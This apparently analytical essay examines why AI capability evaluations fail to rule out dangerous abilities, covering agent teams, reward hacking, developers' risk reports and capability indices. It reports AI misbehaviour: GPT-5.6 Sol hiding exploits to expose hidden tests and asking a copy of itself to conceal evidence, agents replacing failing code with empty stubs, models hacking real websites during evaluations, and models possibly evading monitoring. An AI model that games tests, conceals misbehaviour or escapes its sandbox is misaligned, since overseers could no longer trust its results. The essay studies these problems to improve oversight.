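A model's score is usually the share of tasks that one agent passed. Longer tasks, larger budgets and better tools can bring that score closer to the model's true ability, but some kinds of behaviour would still leave it unchanged. This is because evaluators commonly run one agent per task, give it a self-contained environment, grade it against an answer known in advance, and set the top mark at expert level.

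### One agent per task

METR runs each task repeatedly, but the runs are independent, so the score doesn't reflect how well copies of a model work together. METR also excludes work that people could trivially split up. It counts 1,000 one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. This stops a long list of easy problems from counting as one very hard task, but it also means the suite rarely requires teamwork.

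Coordinating with other agents is a separate skill from coding alone, and agents can be bad at it. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, Wilson Lin describes how Cursor, a coding tool company, ran hundreds of agents at once on single projects. At first the agents had equal status and claimed tasks in a shared file. Twenty of them slowed to the pace of two or three because they spent most of their time waiting for one another. When Cursor stopped making them wait, they avoided difficult tasks and made small, safe changes. The system improved once Cursor divided the agents into planners, which create tasks, and workers, which each finish one task and ignore the rest. GPT-5.2 was a better planner than GPT-5.1-Codex, even though OpenAI had trained the latter specifically for coding. Models' solo coding scores may therefore be a poor guide to how well they would run a team of agents.

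According to R&D World, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 88.8 on one benchmark by itself and 91.9 in a mode that gives parts of the work to other agents. GPT-5.5 had scored 88.0, so adding agents raised the score more than the new model did. But because a single agent already scored almost 90, the test had little room to show what a team could do that one agent couldn't.

In July 2026, about 700 OpenAI agents acted together against Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a test meant to score each agent separately (Ajeya Cotra, *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, 2026).

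### A self-contained environment

METR makes its tasks self-contained so that they are fair to both people and agents, but most real work depends on earlier conversations, unwritten knowledge and existing code. In a project that lasts weeks, a shortcut may cause trouble two weeks later, and each new session has to continue from notes left in an earlier one. A score on self-contained tasks gives little evidence of how a model would handle these conditions.

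A score can miss failures as well as successes. Nicholas Carlini's *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes* describes how a team of agents at Anthropic wrote a compiler, a program that turns source code into instructions a computer can run. Near the end of the two-week project, new features frequently broke old ones. A short task that starts from nothing is unlikely to expose this weakness, because there is little working code to break.

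Evaluators could write self-contained tasks that take months, but in *Revisiting a prediction ten months early*, a post on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Cotra doubts that many exist. Cotra argues that few tasks take a year in the way that fixing one simple bug takes an hour, and that big software projects may mostly be bundles of tasks that take a few weeks each. In the extreme case, agents that reliably finish 80-hour tasks could make steady progress on projects of any size, with some agents managing and others doing the individual tasks.

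Cotra expects splitting a long project into smaller tasks to work only partly, since dividing up a six-month project cleanly enough might itself be a two-month task. A single-agent suite doesn't test that division, so a perfect score on 80-hour tasks wouldn't show whether a model could do it. A colleague of Cotra's has proposed measuring difficulty by the calendar time a large team would need. That is about the same as the time one person needs for METR's current tasks, but it could be far shorter for a project that splits up easily. A model's time horizon could then rise steeply while the work became only a little harder.

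### An answer known in advance

A grading program needs something to compare the model's work with, such as a hidden string, a reference solution or a set of tests. Usually this means somebody has already solved the problem. An evaluator could have tested whether Claude Mythos Preview could carry out known attacks on HAWK, but the answer key would not have included the attack it discovered.

This limit is less strict than it seems, because checking a result often takes less knowledge than finding it. A program can confirm that a secret key works without information about how the model recovered it. Evaluators can therefore give credit for a new method, and even set unsolved problems, as long as they ask for a result they can check. The score still omits discoveries that nobody asked for, such as a serious flaw in software that the task happened to use.

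### A top mark at expert level

If a model gets full marks for matching an expert, a solution twice as good gets the same score. Harder tasks won't help if the maximum score on each is still set by an expert's solution. Open-ended scores avoid the problem, as in the NanoGPT task, where fewer training steps always count as better.

A model can also be faster or cheaper than experts while producing worse work. Carlini says the compiler's code is nowhere near the quality an expert would produce, but estimates that it cost a fraction of what it would have cost him to write it alone. A grader who compared only code quality would rank the agents below an expert and not record the lower cost.

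### A browser, a compiler and a game

In February 2026, the longest 50% time horizon METR had measured was about 12 hours. That month, Cotra pointed to agents that had written a web browser and a C compiler and ported a giant game, work that would take a person weeks or months. Cotra thought the results, though imperfect, went beyond what "a naive reading" of the agents' measured horizons would suggest.

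Cursor's browser and Carlini's compiler fit that description. So does a port by the developer vjeux, who had Claude translate Pokémon Showdown, a battle simulator, from JavaScript into Rust. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) describes a larger project that followed in May, in which agents translated Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript, into Rust.

| Project | Agents and time | Code written | Cost | Human help | Known defects |
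|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Hundreds, about a week | Over 1 million lines | Not given | Design of roles and prompts | Only partly works |
| C compiler | 16, two weeks | 100,000 lines | Just under $20,000 | Tests and working environment | Needs another compiler for some steps; produces slow programs |
| Game port | Claude in a loop, four weeks | About 100,000 lines | Not given | "Constant babysitting" | 80 mismatches in 2.4 million battles |
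| Bun | Up to 64, 11 days | About 1 million lines | About $165,000 | Planning and close monitoring | 19 regressions, since fixed |

The browser is the least finished of the four. *Cursor used a swarm of AI agents powered by OpenAI to build* (Goldman, 2026) quotes Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, as writing that it "kind of works" after a week without human intervention. In *Scaling long-running autonomous coding*, a post about Lin's article, the developer Simon Willison (2026) recalls that he had just predicted a full browser built mostly by AI by 2029.

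The compiler can build the Linux operating system for three types of processor, and it passes 99% of most compiler test suites. It still relies on GCC, an established compiler, for one stage of starting Linux on ordinary PCs. Even with its optimisations on, it produces less efficient programs than GCC does with optimisations off. Chris Lattner, who created several widely used compiler tools, reviewed the code and was generally impressed, according to Willison (2026), in *The Claude C Compiler*.

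Carlini's agents used nearly 2,000 sessions at about $10 each, which is what an average hacking run costs in AISI's tests. Unusually, all the sessions contributed to the same program.

That cooperation broke down when the agents tried to compile Linux. Every agent hit the same bug, fixed it, and overwrote the others' changes. Carlini solved this by compiling most of Linux with GCC and only a random selection of files with the new compiler, so that different agents ran into different bugs. A person therefore worked out how to divide the job, which is the step Cotra expects to be hard.

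The game port also depended on a person to organise it. Claude first produced thousands of lines that compiled, but it had simplified anything complicated and represented the same move in two incompatible ways. vjeux then had a script place each original function beside its translation and split the code into small files. Once both versions could play the same random battles, Claude compared them and fixed about one difference every 20 minutes for three weeks, without intervention during that stage.

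Bun already had a test suite with over a million checks. Sumner spent about three hours planning the translation with Claude, and two more copies of the model were told to look for faults in each change. At one point the agents removed errors by replacing the faulty functions with empty stand-ins, so Sumner had to change their instructions. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

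Bun is one of several such cases. Within a month, individual developers at Anthropic migrated ten code packages, each with tens to hundreds of thousands of lines. One of these migrations used hundreds of agents over a weekend.

These are successes that their makers chose to publish, so they don't show how often such projects fail. All but the game port come from companies that sell AI models or coding tools. The projects also had unusually clear goals, and the compiler, the port and Bun each had an existing program or test suite to check against. METR's tasks are less precisely specified. Cotra suggests that agents already had a horizon of more than a hundred hours on extremely well-specified software tasks.

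METR's 12-hour estimate could therefore be right for the kind of task METR tested and still be weak evidence of how large a project agents can finish when they can split up the work and check each piece. How far this applies to dangerous capabilities depends largely on whether the harmful project allows such checks, which are usually easier in hacking than in biology.

### Scoring a run that cheats

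Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the task's designers did not intend. METR looks for it with language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious runs and decide how to score them. METR's standard method counts a cheating run as a failure, even if the grading program recorded a pass.

With GPT-5.6 Sol, that rule largely determined the result. METR (2026) detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with ReAct, and estimated the 50% time horizon in three ways:

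| Treatment of cheating runs | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Suppose a model solves a task honestly in four runs out of ten, cheats in four and fails in two. Counting the cheating runs as failures gives a success rate of 40%, which assumes the model could not have solved the task honestly in any of them. Discarding them gives 67%, which assumes it would have done as well in them as in the other six. Counting them as successes gives 80%. For Sol, discarding the cheating runs also left no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate. METR does not consider any of its three figures for Sol a robust measurement.

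Counting cheating as failure is reasonable if the aim is to measure whether a model can do the task, since exploiting a grading bug is not part of it. But a model may cheat on a task it could have solved honestly, and the score then underestimates its ability. When a developer wants to rule out a capability, underestimating it is more dangerous than overestimating it. Evaluators can avoid this error by fixing the loophole and running the task again, if they have time.

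The score also doesn't record cheating. On one task, Sol hid exploits in its intermediate submissions to reveal the hidden tests. On another, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. Each run counts as zero, the same as a run that went wrong in its first minute. An evaluator concerned about hacking or rule-breaking may learn more from those two runs than from all the honest passes.

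Cheating doesn't always take skill, since a model might find an answer that someone left in the wrong folder. METR also believes that prompts and the exact wording of tasks affect how often models cheat. A high rate of cheating is therefore a reason to investigate further, but it doesn't measure hacking ability.

### What transcripts and open-ended trials can reveal

The four design choices keep larger behaviour out of the score, however carefully evaluators run the test. But evaluators also have transcripts, which record what the model wrote and did at each step, and these can reveal a cheat, an unexpected discovery or a solution better than the expert's. They can't reveal behaviour that the set-up gave the model no chance to show. If an agent works alone for two hours, its transcript won't show how it would divide work among a hundred others or recover from a mistake it made three weeks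 earlier.

Someone also has to read the transcripts. Carlini's agents wrote 140 million tokens. At three-quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 7,000 hours, or three and a half working years, to read them all. Evaluators therefore need software to pick out runs for people to check. METR searches for reward hacking, so a run that is surprising in some other way may go unread.

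Models may also learn to hide their behaviour. METR saw Sol reason about the test environment, and OpenAI reported incidents in which the model tried to get another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misbehaviour. METR was reassured that this behaviour was fairly easy to see. It partly credited OpenAI's decision not to train the model against its written reasoning, because such training could teach a model to conceal its intentions. If a future model misbehaved much less, METR would worry that it had learned to evade monitoring. Checking this would require deep access to the developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release testing doesn't provide.

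To evaluate coordination and long projects, evaluators need open-ended trials that give agents a large goal and let them organise the work themselves. Carlini designed the compiler project as such a trial and repeated it throughout the Claude 4 series. The earlier Opus 4 models could barely produce a working compiler. Opus 4.5 produced one that passed large test suites but couldn't compile any large real program, and Opus 4.6 produced one that could compile Linux. METR's confidence intervals for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 overlap, so the compiler project shows more clearly what changed between them.

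Some of that improvement may be due to Carlini, who kept adding better tests as the agents ran into trouble. The trial with Opus 4.6 also cost more than five times as much as five runs of AISI's hacking suite, and it produced only one result. If the agents had failed, the tests or the way Carlini divided the work might have been the cause, so a trial like this can show that a model has an ability but is poor evidence that it lacks one.

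## What developers decide when their tests no longer rule danger out

If a model fails tasks that are easier than causing the harm, the developer can rule out the dangerous ability. If it scores nearly perfectly on them, the developer can't rule the ability out. But the score doesn't prove the model has the ability either, because a real attack also requires things the tasks left out.

In this hypothetical example, failing the suite changes the estimate of danger more than passing it does. Suppose an evaluator thinks there is a 20% chance that a new model is dangerous. A dangerous model would pass the suite 95% of the time and a harmless one 60% of the time. If the model fails, the chance that it is dangerous falls to 3%. If it passes, the chance rises only to 28%. Now suppose that models have improved so much in general that harmless ones also pass 95% of the time. Either result then leaves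 the estimate at 20%, and the developer needs some other reason to call the model safe.

### Expert-level answers in biology

OpenAI ran into this problem with biology in 2025, when it described its models as "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, help that would have put them at its High threshold. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman reviews the results of OpenAI's reasoning model o3 on four tests of biological knowledge and troubleshooting. The model did well on the first, which OpenAI said was close to saturation, and matched or clearly beat human experts on the other three. Stein-Perlman objects that these scores, if anything, suggest a dangerous model, and that OpenAI didn't explain why it concluded otherwise.

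OpenAI could have had a good explanation, since a novice with expert answers may still lack the materials, equipment or manual skill to use them. If that was its explanation, OpenAI needed to say which obstacle remained and what result would show that it was gone.

Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not yet get people reliably through the key bottlenecks in making such weapons. It published results from six multiple-choice tests without comparing them with human scores. Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4 might be dangerous and that Claude Sonnet 4 was not, but it didn't say which tests it based this on. For an earlier model, it had called one of its biology tests saturated and no longer valid for ruling anything out. According to Stein-Perlman, it didn't mention this in its report on the Claude 4 models.

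The hacking results were also hard to interpret, because neither OpenAI nor Google DeepMind said what score would have been too high. OpenAI argued that its models did not succeed often enough on professional-level capture-the-flag challenges to be dangerous, yet its Deep Research agent solved 70% of them. Google DeepMind's scores were low enough to be reassuring. On its only AI research test, Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, then recalculated it as about 0.72 by allowing the model several attempts.

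Stein-Perlman grants that some of these omissions may have had good reasons. The criticism is still fair, because it takes a company almost no effort to write down what a result would mean, and what would change its mind, before it runs the test.

### A survey of sixteen staff

Anthropic was more open about the problem in February 2026. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, the testing report published with the model, it said the model had saturated most of the company's automated tests of AI research. Those tests therefore no longer gave useful evidence for ruling out the next threshold, according to a passage quoted in *The Memo* (2026).

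One of these tests has no maximum score. The model rewrites a kernel, a small program that runs on a computer chip, and evaluators measure how much faster it gets. *Claude Opus 4.6*, an online summary, reports a 190-fold speed-up for Opus 4.6 with the standard scaffold and a 399-fold speed-up for Claude Mythos Preview, so evaluators could still use the task to tell the two models apart. But Opus 4.6 had reached 427-fold with an experimental scaffold, well past the 300-fold mark that Anthropic equated with about 40 hours of expert work. Once models exceed the pass mark, evaluators may still be able to rank them with a test that can no longer rule anything out.

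Anthropic fell back on surveying 16 employees about whether Opus 4.6 could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its scaffold and tools. If so, the model might have needed the safeguards of ASL-4, the fourth of Anthropic's "AI Safety Levels". Anthropic reported that none of the 16 believed the model met the threshold.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic got that result. The most reassuring answer available was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)", so someone who thought the chance was 1% had to choose the same answer as someone who thought it was 49%. Even a unanimous answer was therefore consistent with a risk of almost 50%. METR recommended adding an option for less than 1%, or letting people write in any percentage.

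Five of the 16 didn't tick that box at first. Anthropic contacted these five and said afterwards that they had been thinking of an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection. One of the five never directly answered the original question, so the accurate result was 15 out of 15, with one answer missing. METR expected Anthropic to correct this.

METR saw no sign that Anthropic had put strong pressure on the five, though it had only summaries of the conversations. The procedure is biased even without pressure. Some people probably misread the question in the reassuring direction too, but Anthropic followed up only with those whose answers implied a higher risk, so it could not correct answers that understated the risk. The survey's title mentioned ASL-4, and Anthropic told staff in the opening line that it would use their answers to rule that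 level in or out. The table with the key question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see".

METR (2026) agreed that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 automating research was very low, but it found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. If it had seen only the original report, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of its own tests and because months of public use had produced no credible reports that the model had automated any important field. The decision to release the model looks right in hindsight, but Anthropic made it before much of that evidence existed, and a company can't rely on evidence from a model's public use when deciding whether to release it.

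In *Claude Opus 4.6*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly thought that Anthropic was right to release the model with the existing safeguards, and that its system for making such decisions had broken down. He added that every other company's system was worse.

### How far to trust staff estimates

Developers also survey staff about how much AI speeds up their work. For Opus 4.6, answers ranged from 30% to 700%, or from 1.3 to 8 times the usual output. METR (2026) found in an early 2025 study that people overestimated AI's effect on the time they spent on tasks by 40 percentage points on average. Overestimates make a model look more capable than it is, which is the safer error when trying to rule out danger. The framing of Anthropic's survey probably had the opposite effect, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

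Staff put their productivity gain from Mythos Preview at about fourfold. Taken literally, this means Anthropic would be equally well off if its technical staff stopped using AI but did four hours' work in every hour, including meetings and thinking. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* calls a gain that large very unlikely. Staff may have meant something narrower, such as writing code four times as fast.

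A test on real research is harder to misread. METR gave Mythos Preview an unpublished machine-learning problem, and the model rediscovered four of the five key insights, compared with two for Opus 4.6. METR estimated that an experienced engineer would need several days to a week to do the same. According to *METR*, an online summary of this work, the model was still a poor judge of which ideas were good, tested its hypotheses too little and drew overconfident conclusions. The sample is small, but the result describes a specific weakness that a later test could check.

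### Assuming that the ability is there

A developer can also stop trying to prove that a model is safe without safeguards, and treat it as having reached a threshold because tests can't show otherwise. OpenAI took this approach, called precautionary classification, with GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model from early 2026 that it classed as High in hacking ability. Anthropic had done much the same with Opus 4 and biological weapons the year before.

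Assuming the danger exists is sensible because a company that is too confident may help someone kill people, which is worse than paying for unneeded safeguards and turning away some legitimate users. It also answers part of Stein-Perlman's criticism, since the developer no longer has to argue that expert-level scores are harmless.

But upgrading safeguards only moves the rule-out to the next threshold. Under the 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, a company document on managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic had to follow any upgrade to ASL-3 safeguards with another assessment to confirm that the model didn't need even stronger ones. This applied to Opus 4.6, which already had ASL-3 safeguards. Anthropic ran its survey because the tests for ASL-4 had stopped working.

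Developers also have to rely on safeguards where they once relied on a low score. In August 2026, Anthropic disclosed a gap in its classifiers, the programs that screen for dangerous requests, that it had missed for eleven months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report of that name, says that Anthropic then raised its earlier assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons, though only to "low". A model stays harmless during such a gap only if it can't help with a weapon.

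Precaution is harder to apply to automated AI research because most of the people who use the model for it are the developer's own staff, so blocking outsiders' requests does little to reduce the risk. A developer that assumed its model was dangerous would have to secure it against theft, monitor its own agents and perhaps slow its own research.

### A threshold for the speed of progress

Since its staff survey, Anthropic has tied the threshold for automated research more closely to results. Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, the threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if there is a "dramatic acceleration" of AI progress, probably because of automation.

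Anthropic defines that acceleration as progress at double the expected rate, and also double the fastest rate it sustained over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much to the work. It must also be plausible that automation accounts for a substantial part of the doubling. Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one. If a developer normally triples its computing each year and also gets three times as much out of each unit, the yearly gain is ninefold. At double the rate, it would be 9 × 9, or 81-fold.

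Doubling the pace of AI progress takes much more than doubling researchers' output, according to a rough estimate in Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Growth in computing provides part of the progress and isn't speeding up, so better algorithms would have to arrive two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and computing for experiments. If the two matter equally, the rate of discovery grows with the square root of labour, and researchers would need to work four to nine times as fast. Cotra raises this to about ten because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. The result depends heavily on the equal weighting. If labour counted for two-thirds, researchers would need to work only about three to five times as fast, before allowing for the loss of easy ideas.

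Cotra's tenfold figure is close to the twelvefold speed-up that Anthropic staff informally reported for the company's internal models in autumn 2026. This lends some support to staff estimates, but both numbers are so rough that the match could be a coincidence.

A rate of progress has advantages over a score because it has no maximum and reflects partial automation, which METR thought Anthropic's February argument had missed. If AI did all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people only chose the direction, research could speed up enormously even though no model had replaced a whole team.

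The main drawback is delay, because Anthropic needs months of results to measure a change in the rate, and by then the models that caused it have been at work for months. The policy also lets Anthropic act on an expected doubling, but predicting one requires the kind of judgement that the staff survey relied on. Measuring the rate also requires a scale, and as Lewis argues, no existing measure of AI capability has equal units.

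Different measures can imply different amounts of progress even for a single model. In its August report, Anthropic described "Model 2", which it planned to use only internally. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Risk Report* that it scored 62.8% on a test of substituting for Anthropic's researchers, well above Mythos Preview's 54.8% and Mythos 5's 50.3%. On AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one number, it was only 1.5 points ahead, or about a month of progress. Mowshowitz suspects that AECI understated the model because Anthropic built it for research rather than general skills.

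### How close to double?

In the public version of that report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably but had not yet doubled its pace. The company was less confident of this than before, partly because its most concrete tests had begun to saturate, as Benzinga (2026) reported.

Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) reports that the private version came closer to the threshold, with a central estimate just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but wrote that the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR, which had access to the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk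 from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.

The estimates kept rising in the autumn. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, cites a speed-up of at least 1.5 from the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 and about 1.7 from a card for Haiku, Anthropic's smaller model. METR's later estimate, which included more internal models, was about 1.9. Someone who looked only at public models could still have argued that progress had jumped once, with Mythos Preview, and otherwise continued at its old pace.

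### Outside investigators with inside access

Outsiders can check such claims only if a developer shows them its data. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about fifteen interviews and examined internal figures on benchmarks, computing, headcount and AI use. METR took no payment from Anthropic but accepted free tokens, which it used mostly to analyse data, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

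METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025:

| Estimate | Pace compared with the earlier period |
|---|---|
| Main analysis, using AECI | 1.9 times (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Including other developers' models | 1.4 times |
| METR's overall judgement | About 2 times, though 1.3 or 3 would not surprise it |

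METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure of 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have scored too low on the index, which would exaggerate its later progress, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. Ben Lorica notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain the acceleration. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If the pace is 1.9 times the old one and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, progress without AI's contribution would run at about 1.2 times the old pace.

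Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment, concluded that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold. Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that week that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. The disagreement can't be settled from the published numbers, because the interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 and the threshold is 2. Anthropic's wording of the threshold does favour Cotra's reading of the cause, since it requires only that automation be a plausible explanation for much of the doubling.

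According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a serious reason, since publishing effective research methods could speed up the process that worries METR. But the redactions also mean that readers have to trust METR's judgement on the central question. METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that both its researchers and Anthropic's were very unsure how to combine it.

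METR could at least disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on the redacted material. It had weaker terms in earlier reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) had to rely on Anthropic's internal report alone, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers kept all their conclusions. Mowshowitz praises Anthropic for allowing the later investigation, but wants Congress to subpoena the company so that legislators can see the full evidence.

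Even the later assessment was limited, because METR didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models, and much of its evidence came from tasks with clear answers. An eleven-week investigation also can't precede every release, though it can check whether the company's own quicker judgements have been reliable.

### At the top threshold

Precautionary classification works as long as the developer has stronger safeguards to adopt and a higher threshold that its tests can still rule out. In August 2026, OpenAI could no longer rule out that Astra's hacking ability had reached Critical, the top level in its framework. Classifying a model as Critical as a precaution may be right, but no higher level remains to rule out, so from then on the case for safety depends on the safeguards.

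Anthropic once pledged to stop training past a certain threshold unless it could be certain the AI would be safe, according to Semafor. It dropped the pledge in 2026, and one executive said that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead". Anthropic argues that if only careful developers pause, the least careful ones set the pace. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal defence of the new policy, adds that Anthropic had always been free to revise its commitments and had warned that it might do so if rivals made no similar ones. That is accurate, but a commitment that depends on rivals protects the public less when competition is strongest.

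Version 3.4 therefore separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the whole industry. It recommends that once AI can automate research, developers make a strong argument that their models won't significantly help anyone, including state-backed users and thieves, cause a catastrophe. Anthropic promises to meet that standard only in some cases where it is confident that other relevant developers are doing the same. Its own plans include ambitious security research, regular checks of its models' behaviour, and logs of all critical AI development work, which AI would search for signs of trouble.

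Monitoring on that scale will be difficult. In one of Anthropic's evaluations, models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed only during a large retrospective review, which it began after similar trouble at OpenAI.

Better tests would help show how far a model has advanced, but they can't rule out a dangerous ability that the model has. An accurate test would confirm the danger, and the developer would then have to show that its safeguards hold or stop using the model. Anthropic warns in its policy that the evidence for those safeguards may be suspect, because by that stage AI systems could be doing much of the research and analysis behind the risk assessment and could be capable of manipulating it.

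## Can trends stand in for the missing measurements?

A saturated test would matter less if capability grew smoothly. Suppose the longest time horizon has doubled every four months for years, and the last model a suite could measure had a horizon of eight hours. A model released four months later should have a horizon of about 16 hours, and an evaluator could predict this without any 16-hour tasks.

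Extrapolating from past trends is the strongest reply to the worry about saturated tests, and experienced people rely on it. In late 2025, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote that the evidence in Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 was weak, partly because the model had saturated most of the tests for hacking and autonomous work. He still agreed that the model was very likely below the relevant thresholds, but his view depended a lot on assuming some continuity with earlier models and on Opus 4.5 not being a big increase in scale. He would have been much less sure from the system card alone. METR used similar reasoning when it treated GPT-5.1-Codex-Max as an incremental improvement on GPT-5.

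Outsiders can seldom check the assumption. One reader replied to Greenblatt that Opus 4.5 had plausibly received much more reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for succeeding at tasks) than Opus 4. If so, Opus 4.5 could have been a larger step than its size suggested.

Even when training methods hardly change, a trend is only a rough guide to any one release. Opus 4.6 followed Opus 4.5 by about two and a half months. At METR's doubling time of 131 days, the time horizon should have risen from just under 5 hours to a little over 7, but METR estimated it at about 12. The difference could be measurement error, since the confidence interval for Opus 4.6 started at about 5 hours.

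### Warning signs before the danger

Safety policies rest on a related assumption that a weaker "precursor" ability will appear before the dangerous one. As long as a model lacks the precursor, the developer treats some further progress as safe. According to Barnett and Thiergart, the first versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's policies discussed this safety buffer explicitly, while OpenAI's framework and a later version of Anthropic's policy depended on it implicitly.

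Suppose the precursor is the ability to do two-hour hacking tasks and the danger begins at 16-hour tasks. The gap is three doublings, which would take about 13 months at 131 days per doubling, or about 9 months at the 89 days METR measured on data from 2024 onwards. A developer that tests every three months would have time to react at either rate.

The plan fails if the gap is smaller than the evaluator thinks, because the dangerous ability can then emerge between two tests. It also fails if both abilities appear together, which Barnett and Thiergart suggest could happen when a third factor produces both. Better memory over long tasks, for instance, might improve two-hour and 16-hour work at once. New tools or prompts could have the same effect on a model that the developer has already tested.

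A missed warning is less serious when the risk is misuse, because the developer can still test the finished model thoroughly and decide not to release it. The developer needs the forecast most when a model might act against the developer's wishes, because such a model could do harm during training or internal use, before anyone has run the final tests.

### Linking many tests on one scale

Extrapolating a trend requires a measure that outlasts individual tests. Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks progress in AI. Its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) links many benchmarks so that models from 2023 and 2026 can be compared on the same scale, even if no single test suits both. Models released in between have taken both older and newer tests, and their scores show how much harder the newer ones are.

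The method comes from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025). It uses the item-response formula with a whole benchmark in place of a single task:

expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−*α*(*C* − *D*)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and *α* is its slope, which determines how sharply the benchmark separates models with capabilities near *D*. Epoch AI estimates all three together from a table of scores, without using release dates or training compute. It sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The scale has no maximum. When it launched, a gain of five points roughly matched a doubling of METR's time horizon.

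Epoch AI's *Methodology* compares two benchmarks that have the same difficulty, 145.4, but different slopes. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and the puzzle test ARC-AGI has a slope of 0.21. The formula gives these expected scores:

| Model's ECI | WeirdML | ARC-AGI |
|---|---|---|
| 140 | 39% | 25% |
| 150 | 59% | 72% |
| 164 | 82% | 98.0% |
| 166 | 84% | 98.7% |

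ARC-AGI separates models well between 140 and 150, but hardly at all between 164 and 166. Jaeho Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 164 and GPT-6 Astra scored 166 when Astra took first place.

The index therefore also depends on tests that the strongest models still fail. Epoch AI includes a model only if at least four of its scores are between 10% and 90%. A model that scored 99% on everything would get no rating, and its scores would show only that it had exceeded what the tests could measure. Combining benchmarks raises the ceiling only to the level of the hardest ones, so someone has to keep adding harder ones.

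A single overall score can also hide how capable a model is in a particular field. Astra scored 166 overall, but 170 on mathematics and 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 was ahead with 167. Epoch AI warns that a highly specialised model may get a low ECI despite being very capable in its own field. A developer that wants to predict hacking ability needs a trend in hacking, and Epoch AI publishes a separate hacking index that uses many tests the general index leaves out.

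Anthropic's version, AECI, has another weakness. It covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, but most models come from Epoch's public data and most benchmarks are Anthropic's own. Few results connect the two, according to an online summary titled *Epoch AI*, so AECI scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's.

### Pretraining loss

Pretraining loss is another measure, and it needs no tasks. In pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, a language model learns to predict the next token in a huge collection of text. The loss measures how badly it predicts. Developers calculate it by averaging the negative natural logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that came next. A model that always gave the right token a 50% chance would have a loss of 0.69, and a perfect predictor would have a loss of zero. No model can reach zero because real text is partly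 unpredictable, but loss has no pass mark, so models' results don't bunch together just below one.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's record of this measure in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pachocki argued that developers should use loss to compare models and to set shared safety standards. Perplexity is the same measure with the logarithm undone. According to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026), GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on text from OpenAI's own code and GPT-4 about 0.91, while a model at about 0.76 began producing groundbreaking mathematics. If these losses use natural logarithms, the typical probability given to the right token rose from 37% to 40% and then to 47%.

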